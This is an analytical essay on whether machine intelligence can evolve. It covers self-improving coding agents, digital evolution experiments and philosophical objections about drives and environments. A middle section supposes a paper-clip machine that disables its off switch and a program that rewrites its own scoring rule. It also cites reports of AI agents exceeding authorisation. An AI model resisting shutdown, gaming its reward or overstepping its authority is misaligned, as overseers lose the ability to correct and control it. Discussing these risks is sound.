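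Suppose the robot has watched a lamp go on and off 1,000 times, and its predictor would have guessed 500 of the changes correctly, no better than tossing a coin. The robot then presses a switch a few times and learns that it controls the lamp. The revised predictor would have got 990 of the same changes right, and the gain of 490 is the reward. Pressing the switch again brings no further gain, so the robot has a reason to move on. Television static brings no gain either, because it is as unpredictable after an hour as it was at the start, though a robot rewarded for surprise alone might watch it forever.

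Schmidhuber thinks this also explains art and creativity. Good art, he says, connects patterns that the observer had not connected before. The connection is surprising at first but eventually becomes familiar and boring.

Such a reward can guide a robot through situations its designer never imagined, which is a large part of what we want from a motive, but it isn't a drive to survive. Schmidhuber's formula adds up reward over the robot's remaining life, so staying alive has value as a way to learn more. The robot will look after its battery only if it can foresee that a flat one would stop it from learning, whereas an animal doesn't need such foresight to eat.

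### The Omega point

Schmidhuber's best-known forecast, in the same paper, relies on the history of computing rather than on Gödel machines or evolution. He observed that major breakthroughs had come at shrinking intervals. About two centuries passed between the first mechanical calculator in 1623 and Charles Babbage's plans for a programmable one, another century before Gödel's work and the first working computers, and another half century before the World Wide Web in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthrough falls in 2015 and all the rest come before 2040, because the intervals after 1990 (25 + 12.5 + 6.25 and so on) add up to 50 years.

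Schmidhuber called the end of this series the Omega point and expected it between 2030 and 2040. He wrote that by then single machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined, if computers kept getting roughly 1,000 times faster every decade. He was convinced that software would keep up.

Schmidhuber then traced the pattern back 40,000 years, to modern humans leaving Africa, and gave reasons to distrust it. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the Omega point, so he may have picked events that suit his hopes. A historian in 1525 could have used the printing press, the European rediscovery of America and the Reformation to forecast that history would converge around 1540. Perhaps people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. These good reasons leave little of the forecast beyond an extrapolation of computing power.

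### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each change will help. They considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one system and hinder another. Their system instead makes a change and then tests the result.

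The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with some Python code that lets it read, write and run programs. This first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests this child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Agents with high scores or few children are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

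Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. The problems in SWE-bench Verified require changes to existing Python projects, and those in Polyglot require short programs in several languages. The researchers also tested the best agents with other language models and on the other set of problems.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
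| Polyglot, sample used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The two Polyglot rows show that selecting the best agent on a small test can exaggerate its gains. The best agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 problems used to select it, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. Some of the apparent gain was luck, though most of it was real. The agents also did better on problems that had played no part in their selection, although those selected on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench.

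The agents made sensible engineering changes, learning to view a file by lines instead of all at once, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a bad change made later progress harder. When they let the original agent make every modification, the early gains soon tapered off. So the improved agents were better than the original at improving agents, at least within programming.

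However, people still chose the language model, the benchmarks, and the rules for selecting parents and keeping agents, and these never changed. Zhang and colleagues accept that the model's abilities limit the system. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people but fell short of the leading commercial systems.

The system is only loosely Darwinian. A language model proposes each change after studying past failures, so variation is far from blind, and agents do not compete for places in the archive because each one stays there once added. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) suggests that a feasible Gödel machine was out of reach until language-model agents arrived, but the machine these agents made feasible lacks the proofs on which Schmidhuber's guarantee depends.

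### Successors

Schmidhuber helped develop a rival system. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. They therefore judge an agent by its whole clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. Suppose one agent solves 20 problems out of 50 and its three children solve 10, 12 and 8, while another solves only 15 and its children solve 25, 30 and 30. The first family has solved 50 problems out of 200 and the second 100, so the second agent is the more promising parent despite its lower score.

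The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.67 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50 and 53.33 per cent for two earlier systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also used less computing time, but its lead in score is modest. If the test had 60 problems, as one stage of the earlier work did, the three systems solved 34, 30 and 32. A more promising result is that one of its agents, developed with a small model, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents when the researchers gave it a larger model and a related set of problems.

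Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true long-term value of every clade could reproduce a Gödel machine's choices. This result assumes that proofs use no resources, that trials can be repeated and that only the final agent's score matters. Schmidhuber designed the original machine for a single life in which searching takes time, so the new system approximates a much simplified version of it.

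Another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine is that people wrote the step that reads an agent's results and tells it what to improve next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that step part of the code that agents can rewrite. The earlier design works for programming because an agent that programs better is also better at rewriting its own code, but an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at improving itself.

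The new system roughly matched the old one at programming and outperformed it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Its agents also added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. When the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, they were still good at producing better successors. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that had solved the earlier tasks.

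These experiments show that systems below the human level can improve their own successors, which Chalmers thought was not obvious. They show this only in a narrow field and with a language model that people trained. They do not show that the gains continue without limit, and in *Hyperagents* Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, people set the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents, and these did not change.

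## The objection that machines have no drive to survive

The self-rewriting coding agents improve because people score them and build on the ones that do well. If the scoring stopped, the agents would have no drive to improve or even to keep running. Landgrebe and Smith think this lack of drive is one reason intelligence cannot evolve in machines.

They make the point in the coda to their 2021 preprint. They write that our ancestors became intelligent through interactions that no plan guided. There was only "the drive to survive and reproduce that is built into every living organism", which led to intelligence through an immense series of processes, almost all of them due to chance. Nobody knows how to engineer that drive, so in their view nobody can set up the conditions for intelligence to evolve.

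The coda is about a page long and does not define the drive. It also assumes, without saying so, that a population must have the drive before selection can make its members intelligent, and that people would have to build the drive in because it could not arise by itself. Even if both assumptions are right, "we do not know how" describes what engineers could do in 2021 and does not establish the conclusion that the drive cannot be built.

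### Where the idea comes from

The preprint gives no source for its claim about the drive. It cites "Urge and Molecular Biology", a 1963 *Nature* article by the biochemist Peter Mora, but only for the statement that all living organisms are complex systems. Mora used "urge" for the tendency of living things to maintain and reproduce themselves, and he doubted that the methods of physics and chemistry could explain it.

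Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that they draw on the German philosophers Max Scheler and Arnold Gehlen for questions about human nature and psychology. Scheler held that even plants have an unconscious urge, and that the human spirit has no energy of its own and must take it from the drives we share with animals. Gehlen thought that people have few fixed instincts but far more drive than their immediate needs require, and that they put the surplus into work, language and institutions. If Scheler and Gehlen are right, human intelligence depends on motives much older than it is.

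Both were writing about organisms, especially people. Neither shows that drives must exist before selection starts, or that only living things can have them. Mora's doubt would be more damaging, because a property that physics and chemistry can't explain is unlikely to appear in a computer. But biologists have since explained simple cases of it in detail. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles. When its receptors detect a rising concentration of food, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the food. A programmer can write that rule in a few lines of code, though that would not reproduce the rest of the bacterium.

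### Drivenness is not a drive

The preprint covers only drive, while the book adds drivenness, the steady supply of energy that keeps a system out of equilibrium. A hurricane is driven as long as it stays over warm water, but it does nothing to stay there and dies down over land.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish being driven from having a drive to survive. According to Hawley, whose review quotes their ninth chapter, they separate animate from inanimate drivenness. Living things make their own energy-storing molecules from sunlight or chemical compounds, which allows them to survive and reproduce. Inanimate drivenness "requires external energy supply and does not induce survival or reproduction".

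In a footnote to the preprint, Landgrebe and Smith accept that phones and laptops dissipate energy, but consider this irrelevant to the machines' purpose and to the argument. In another footnote, they treat a steam engine as a simple system in terms of its main function and a complex one in terms of the energy lost in its boiler. This is reasonable, since we can't learn anything about a spreadsheet from the heat of the laptop running it.

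But it also means that they can't infer the computer's lack of drive from a lack of energy flow. They say the computer lacks animate drivenness, which they identify by the survival and reproduction that come with it. So saying that machines lack it is very close to saying that machines have no drive to survive, and the physics gives us no separate reason to believe this.

Plants and animals also get their energy from outside, so the contrast with machines on this point is less sharp than it sounds. Unlike a laptop, they collect and store that energy themselves. A robot that carries a solar panel and moves out of the shade does a little of this, although it cannot grow or repair the panel.

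Landgrebe and Smith also argue, as Hawley reports, that machines cannot have animate drivenness because nobody can model even an archaeon. In this single-celled organism, more than 100,000 biomolecules interact and change in ways that keep it alive. This would be a serious obstacle if a machine could get a drive only by copying an organism molecule by molecule, but selection has never required anyone to model an organism first.

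In his review of the book, Simon replies that digital systems can arguably have all the features of a complex system, including drivenness, if we assess them from inside the simulation. One of his examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The inside view is the right one for evolution, because a simulated creature that lives on simulated plants is under pressure to find them regardless of where the computer gets its electricity.

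### Does the drive have to come first?

Natural selection requires variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but not a drive to survive. In the earlier example of programs A and B, the As took over because they left 1.1 copies each, and neither type preferred anything.

Molecules have no drive to survive, but selection changes them too. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. After a short time they moved a small sample into a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times. Molecules that copied faster took over, and the RNA became simpler. By the end it had lost more than four-fifths of its length, because in a test tube it no longer needed the parts that let it infect bacteria.

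Landgrebe and Smith could answer that "drive" means whatever makes a thing persist and reproduce. They need a meaning about this broad because they ascribe the drive to every living organism, including bacteria. But then Spiegelman's RNA comes close to having a drive, and so does any self-copying program, which people have known how to write for decades. If a drive instead involves something like hunger or fear, then only some animals have one, and they evolved from ancestors that did not, so selection must have produced it. On either meaning, selection can begin before anyone has installed a drive.

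That leaves the question of whether selection inside a computer produces anything like one.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Earlier digital worlds such as Tierra and Avida started with a self-copying program that a person had written. The basic experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a section of code. The other byte values are not instructions, so most of a random program does nothing when it runs.

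In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program for a limited number of steps, and cuts it in half again. Instructions and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nobody scores the programs, and the computer never adds or removes any.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers analysed one of these programs, a short loop that copies one byte into its partner's half, moves the reading pointer one way and the writing pointer the other, and repeats. The loop writes the copy backwards, but the copy works because the program reads the same in both directions.

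Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then looked for the cause of the takeovers. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutations as with them. Lucky starting code was rarely responsible, since only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover in the first 128 rounds. Even when the researchers planted a working self-copier in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time, because other programs or mutations can easily destroy a lone copier. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

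Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this explanation in *BFF*. Two of them had worked on the earlier paper, whose method detected self-copiers only once they had taken over. The new team tested each program directly by running it against random partners through a chain of five copies and checking how many of its 64 bytes survived. They used a slightly different version of the language and compared the soup with plain random search.

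| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra value that helps to line up the pointers | 94,000 |

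The comparison holds even when random search changes a few bytes at a time, as the soup does, instead of replacing whole programs. When Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 per round, the best mixture still needed just 1.9 million tests to find a self-copier. So the soup is not especially good at producing self-copiers. People did choose the better mixtures, which the researchers compare to starting with a soup already rich in the precursors of life.

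Once a self-copying program appears, it can spread only if there are other programs to overwrite, which a program mutating by itself doesn't have. In the soup, the first self-copier appeared by luck and then spread by natural selection, and neither step required a drive to survive.

Some of the programs in the 2024 experiments developed a kind of protection. In one run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced, the first self-copier appeared around round 2,355 but could not tolerate bytes with the value zero. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a new family of copiers took over. In another experiment, with a different language, self-copiers usually had a long stretch of useless code before the working part. The researchers think this padding probably helped because the computer started running code at random places, and starting halfway through the working part usually caused an error. The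 padding made that less likely, although it also meant fewer copies.

These results depend on the language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. In a variant they designed to make copying easier, it took 25. No self-copier arose in either, even after billions of executions, although ones the researchers planted often took over. This kind of evolution seems to start only where people have chosen a language in which copying takes little code. The programs that did arise have something like a drive to reproduce, but they do little besides copy themselves, and they don't look for food or avoid danger.

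### Staying alive without a reward

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), of the US Naval Research Laboratory, took the opposite approach in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*. They built copying into the set-up, but survival had to evolve. They used games and robot tasks that normally have a score and replaced the score with death.

In the simplest case, each "organism" is a small neural network that balances a pole on a cart and dies if the pole falls. The organisms live in a row of 32 cells. At every step, each has some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if that cell is empty, so those that live longer tend to leave more copies. The first 200 organisms lived about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row.

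In the video game Pong, an organism died when its opponent scored. The organisms found a spot where they could leave the paddle still while the opponent returned the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, shooting the last alien ends the game and the organism's life, so the organisms learned to shoot all the aliens except one and then dodge its fire. An organism that boxed against a computer opponent died if it fell behind on points. Early winners attacked quickly, but the match also ended as soon as either boxer reached 100 points, and more cautious boxers that ran down the clock eventually replaced them.

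These organisms received no reward for staying alive, but Schmidgall and Hays did supply the copying, the mutations and the definition of death, which in Pong is losing a point. Their pole-balancers also show a limit of survival as a source of intelligence. Once organisms that never died filled the row, there were no free cells for offspring, so evolution stopped with organisms only as good as the task required.

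### Building motives in

Some researchers have tried to give machines motives more directly. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman described simulated creatures that lived among plants they could eat and predators that could kill them. Each creature inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and another that rated how good its current situation was. During its life, learning changed only the action network, using the other network's ratings as feedback. Ackley and Littman never told the creatures that food was good. Creatures whose inherited ratings led them to learn useful habits left more descendants, so the ratings evolved, much as our taste for sugar did. Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longer than populations that could do only one.

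In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which rewards an evolving creature ought to have. Their computer gave many different reward functions to learning agents and kept the one whose agents had the highest fitness at the end of their lives. In one test, only relief from hunger counted towards fitness, but an agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best rewards they found also made it pleasant not to be thirsty. A motive for drinking had come out of the search, although drinking had no value in itself. (Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity also gives an agent a motive beyond its task, but he wrote it by hand.)

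Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin presented in 2014, comes closest to an animal's needs. The agent has internal variables, such as blood sugar or temperature, each with an ideal level. Its "drive", in their terminology, is the distance between its present state and the ideal one, and its reward is the amount by which an action reduces that distance:

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

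Suppose the ideal level of sugar is 100 and a meal adds 20. An agent at 70 has a drive of 30, which the meal reduces to 10, so the reward is 20. An agent at 95 has a drive of 5, and the same meal takes it to 115, where the drive is 15, so the reward is −10. The value of food therefore depends on how hungry the agent is, as it does for animals, and nobody has to write separate rules for hunger and fullness. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that seeks the most reward in the long run will keep its internal state as steady as it can.

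So engineers know how to build something that acts like a drive. But a person chose the variable and the number 100. If the agent's sugar falls to zero, nothing happens to it unless the programmer has coded a consequence.

### A stake of its own

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), thought that this difference was fundamental. An organism exists only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it consists of, so it has needs, and things can go well or badly for it. A machine with feedback, such as a torpedo that steers towards its target, still exists when it is switched off, and its purpose belongs to the people who made it.

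Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves, have built on Jonas's idea. One of them, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, argued that an engineer who gives a robot an internal variable and programs it to keep that variable within limits has only added another goal of her own. In 2000 he tried a less direct approach, evolving simulated robots that approached lights while the activity of their artificial neurons stayed within certain bounds. Whenever a neuron left its bounds, its connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so that the robots turned away from the light. This pushed neurons out of their bounds, so their connections kept changing, and after a long time some robots were approaching lights again, although he had never selected them for coping with swapped sensors. Even so, he did not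 think the robots cared about lights, because they were at most preserving a habit and not, like an organism, their own lives.

Jonas and Di Paolo may well be right that such a machine has nothing at stake, but behaviour is enough for intelligence as Chalmers defines it to evolve. If one line of robots recharges because of a rule and another doesn't recharge at all, the first will leave more copies, whether or not a flat battery matters to those robots.

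The objection has more force when it concerns the range of dangers a machine can respond to. An organism's body can fail in countless ways, so selection can produce descendants that avoid dangers nobody listed, whereas a robot whose survival is represented by one programmed variable responds only to that variable. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that the robots would have to protect bodies that can be harmed. The self-copying programs of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues are already a little closer to organisms in this respect, because a program ceases to exist when another overwrites it, and no variable represents its survival.

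### Goals without instincts

So far we have assumed, as Landgrebe and Smith claim, that intelligence needs a drive. People who study the risks of AI have disagreed about this for years, partly because they use similar words for different things. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry complains that we use "goal" both for the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, and for the narrow targets that people program into digital systems.

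The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro thought that a system with such a target could come to protect itself without evolving. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, acquire resources and try to stop others from harming them, because these things help with almost any goal.

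Suppose a machine makes 100 paper clips a day, has 30 days, and chooses whatever leads to the most clips. It estimates an even chance that its owners will switch it off after the tenth day. If it does nothing, it can expect 2,000 clips, halfway between 1,000 and 3,000. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it can expect 2,900. It will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and survival is not part of its goal.

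The example assumes that the machine knows about the switch, can disable it, plans a month ahead, and has a goal that includes no penalty for interfering. If its goal were to make 100 clips today, it would lose the whole day's work by disabling the switch and gain nothing. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* points out that the strength of both claims depends on which goals such agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

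Telmo Menezes drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) uses the example of a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame. A program earns 100 points for putting the tiles in order, minus one for every move. If the program can change its own scoring rule, it can replace it with one that returns infinity however the tiles are arranged. No score is higher, so the program has no reason to do anything else and becomes inert. Menezes thinks people cannot prevent this in a superintelligence, because by definition it can get around their protections in ways they could not foresee.

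The result depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. Changing the rule scores infinity under the new rule, but under the old rule a program that spends one step on the change and leaves the tiles in disorder scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98. A machine whose goal is ordered tiles would therefore keep its rule, and Omohundro expects most systems to protect their goals for this reason, although he allows for exceptions. A machine whose only goal is a high score would change the rule. Researchers do not know which of these a superintelligence would resemble. Even the second machine might not become harmless, because it would have a reason to keep itself running if it added up its score over time.

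Menezes thinks that evolved machines would escape inertia, because selection removes any that stop trying to persist. A designed superintelligence might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to change its own goal. He adds that better protection of the goal would make this more likely, and so make the machine more dangerous. Menezes therefore agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that lasting intelligence needs an evolved tendency to persist, but he expects machines that evolve to have one. Boudry likewise argues that we shouldn't expect instincts for self-preservation in AI unless we let it evolve by blind natural selection. (Whether competition between AI companies already selects for selfish traits is disputed.)

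The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether intelligence requires wants. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025; later retitled *The Resource Frame*), he argues that our expectations about intelligent agents come from biological evolution, whereas AI is shaped by different selection pressures. Developers keep a question-answering system because its answers are good, and a drive to survive would not improve them. Drexler suggests that we think of AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct, and ask what to build with it instead of what it will want. If he is right, the lack of a survival drive may stop machines from evolving as animals did, but it doesn't stop people from making them intelligent in other ways.

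*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt this objection. Humanity solves its big scientific and engineering problems through people and institutions that pursue their objectives doggedly, and the essay argues that a mind without some tenacity is unlikely to match that output. Tenacity is much less than a drive to survive, and it does not seem to require an evolutionary history like ours, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in 2026 in which AI agents pursuing a task went beyond what people had authorised.

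## The objection that machines have no environment to evolve in

Bacteria have a drive to survive by almost any definition, and they have had more than three billion years to evolve intelligence. Nearly all of them have stayed small and simple, because a bacterium usually leaves more descendants by dividing quickly than by working things out. Something in the environments of a few animal lineages favored intelligence despite its drawbacks, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that we can give machines such an environment.

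Landgrebe and Smith attribute our ancestors' intelligence to their interactions with inanimate nature and with competing organisms. They hold that we do not understand the evolutionary pressure that such surroundings exert, and cannot model it except in "highly artificial conditions such as a Petri dish".

Critics who raise this objection are right that we don't fully understand the pressures that made us intelligent. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, and he argued that social life had driven the growth of the brain. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit eaters had about a quarter more brain tissue than leaf eaters. An engineer who wanted to recreate those pressures would not know whether to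 simulate social life or the search for food.

However, people can apply a selection pressure without having a model of it. In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues filled a Petri dish more than a metre long with bands of jelly. The outer bands contained no antibiotic, the next contained slightly more than the bacteria could survive, and each band after that contained ten times as much as the one before. The bacteria spread to the edge of each new band, stopped until a mutant appeared that could live there, and then spread again. Within two weeks they were growing in 1,000 times the dose that had first stopped them. The researchers had set the doses without predicting the mutations or modelling the cells.

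People can exert evolutionary pressure, but the dispute is about whether they can exert the kind that leads to intelligence. The experiment with bacteria in a dish gives some reason for doubt, because the researchers chose a single problem, and bacteria that have solved it have nothing further to solve.

Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, makes a similar argument without the mathematics. He says that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are the proper measure of it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so we would have to provide an equivalent by explicitly representing or replicating it. Deery writes that we cannot, though he ends with the weaker claim that it is unclear how. His conclusion is also limited to intelligence "in anything like the way" that evolved species have it. Chalmers could accept that, since his definition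 concerns only what a machine can do.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no amount of effort spent simulating a richer world would be enough, because organisms can exploit new affordances and programs can't. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is something an animal's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps her out.

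The same object can have different uses for different users. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or as the chassis of a tractor, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such uses in advance, because they depend on the user's goals and abilities, which keep changing. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, because a paperweight has to be heavy and a nutcracker needs hard corners.

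A program starts with a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations. It can combine them in a vast number of ways, as a child can with Lego bricks. But Roli and colleagues think it can never go beyond that stock, whereas a child can cut up the bricks and tape them together. They conclude that neither open-ended evolution nor human-level generality is possible in a computer.

They don't think a robot's contact with the real world would help. A robot with the goal of opening coconuts might bump into the engine block and record that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot tell that these properties matter and that having pushed the block to the left does not. If the solution takes several such discoveries, and none of them brings the robot measurably closer to its goal, it will succeed only by luck. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues, much as Jonas did,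 that this difference between machines and living things arises because living things make themselves and can therefore set their own goals.

The argument is strongest against simulations whose makers list the uses of things, such as code in which only certain objects count as food. Other simulations list properties instead. If a program models weight, hardness and shape well enough, a simulated engine block will crack a simulated coconut even if the programmer never thought of it. Roli and colleagues allow for such cases but say that the result was already implied by the program's starting description. Perhaps so, but real engine blocks also behave as they do because of a short list of particles and forces, and people still find new uses for them. Evolution depends on whether the simulated physics is detailed enough to allow surprises, which is a matter of degree.

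There is also a physical counterexample. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to connect transistors on a circuit board, scoring each circuit on how well it produced a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits generated no oscillation themselves but worked as radios, using the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Nobody had specified radio reception as an option. Bird and Layzell chose the goal, so this falls short of an organism setting its own, but blind variation and selection did find a new use of the surroundings.

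Roli and colleagues accept that programs can reproduce many, perhaps most, of the things an organism does, and that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it lacks, though the model will never be complete. They also accept that observation may not be able to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They answer that their account explains more about organisms. On Chalmers's definition of intelligence, their concessions matter more than this answer.

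### What a written score leaves out

A fitness function rewards only what its author thought to score, so an engineer who wants robots that can open doors has to think of doors, put them in the simulation and decide how many points to give for opening one.

Each new species in a pond solves a problem and creates new problems or opportunities for its neighbours. Nobody has to design these problems. Algae compete for light until an animal evolves that eats them. Thicker walls, which had been a waste of material, now help algae leave more descendants. Stronger jaws then become an advantage for the grazers. The remains of thick-walled algae pile up on the bottom, where other animals can burrow in them.

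*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes replacing reward functions in AI with competition for energy. Small computing units would draw on a limited supply, and those that ran out would dissolve. Zare claims this would make reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing what people wanted, structurally impossible. But he also calls the energy rule a designed selection criterion, and units could exploit flaws in that rule just as AI systems exploit flaws in a score. He reports no experiment, though others had tried the basic idea more than thirty years earlier.

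### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to reproduce something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991), he argued that digital creatures could match natural selection's creativity only if they were free to invent their own fitness functions. His simulated world, Tierra, was a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Nobody scored the programs, which competed for memory and processor time. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly older ones.

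One early mutation changed one bit in the marker at the start of a program's copying routine, making it look like the marker at the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra allowed programs to run code in a neighbour's memory (though not to alter it), so the offspring used the copying routines of nearby programs. Because these parasites had little more than half as much to copy as their hosts, they outcompeted them.

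Programs of 79 instructions then appeared that the parasites could not exploit, followed later by a parasite of 51 instructions that could exploit them. Ray also found hyper-parasites, which took over the processor of a parasite that used their copying routine and used it to copy themselves. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to one another, and later cheats that slipped between two cooperating neighbours and intercepted their control signals.

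Ray had written none of this into the ancestor, so Tierra is good evidence that pressure from competitors can arise in a computer. But he did design a language of 32 instructions that could tolerate mutation, because nearly every random change to an ordinary machine-code program breaks it.

The programs never did anything except copy themselves in new ways. In an environment made of memory and processor time, a shorter program usually copies faster, and the cooperating programs were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Ray said his system still fell far short of the Cambrian explosion. Roli and colleagues looked back over three decades of such simulations and say the simulations always tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity.

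### Avida

Avida, a later system of the same type, lets researchers reward programs for doing something besides copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled a simulated world with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could replicate but do nothing else. Programs that carried out logical operations on strings of 32 zeros and ones received extra energy, which let them run faster.

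The hardest of the nine operations, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so that 0110 and 0011 give 1010. The language had only one logical instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it in the right arrangement. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. Performing one of the simplest operations doubled a program's energy, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine operations received about 33 million times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none.

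Lenski and colleagues changed which operations brought extra energy and kept everything else the same.

| Operations that brought extra energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more programs, an average of about 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine operations were rewarded. Without rewards for simpler operations, selection did not favor programs that had the parts needed to build EQU.

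The 360 populations lived under 36 different reward lists, and EQU evolved under every list, so no particular steps were required. Fitness also did not always rise along the way. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

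Lenski and colleagues rewarded useful steps, which some readers might say made the result too easy to get. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, since Darwin expected complex organs to develop through simpler ones that were already useful. They are right about the theory, but this leaves a difficulty for anyone who wants to evolve general intelligence. People could list eight steps towards EQU because it is a small, well-understood operation. Nobody has such a list for intelligence, and the results suggest that rewarding only the finished product would be useless. The designer doesn't need to know the right path, though, only to offer enough useful steps.

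The experiment also rewarded only nine operations. The population that the researchers traced underwent another 233 genetic changes after EQU appeared and eventually performed all nine, after which no new operation could earn a reward.

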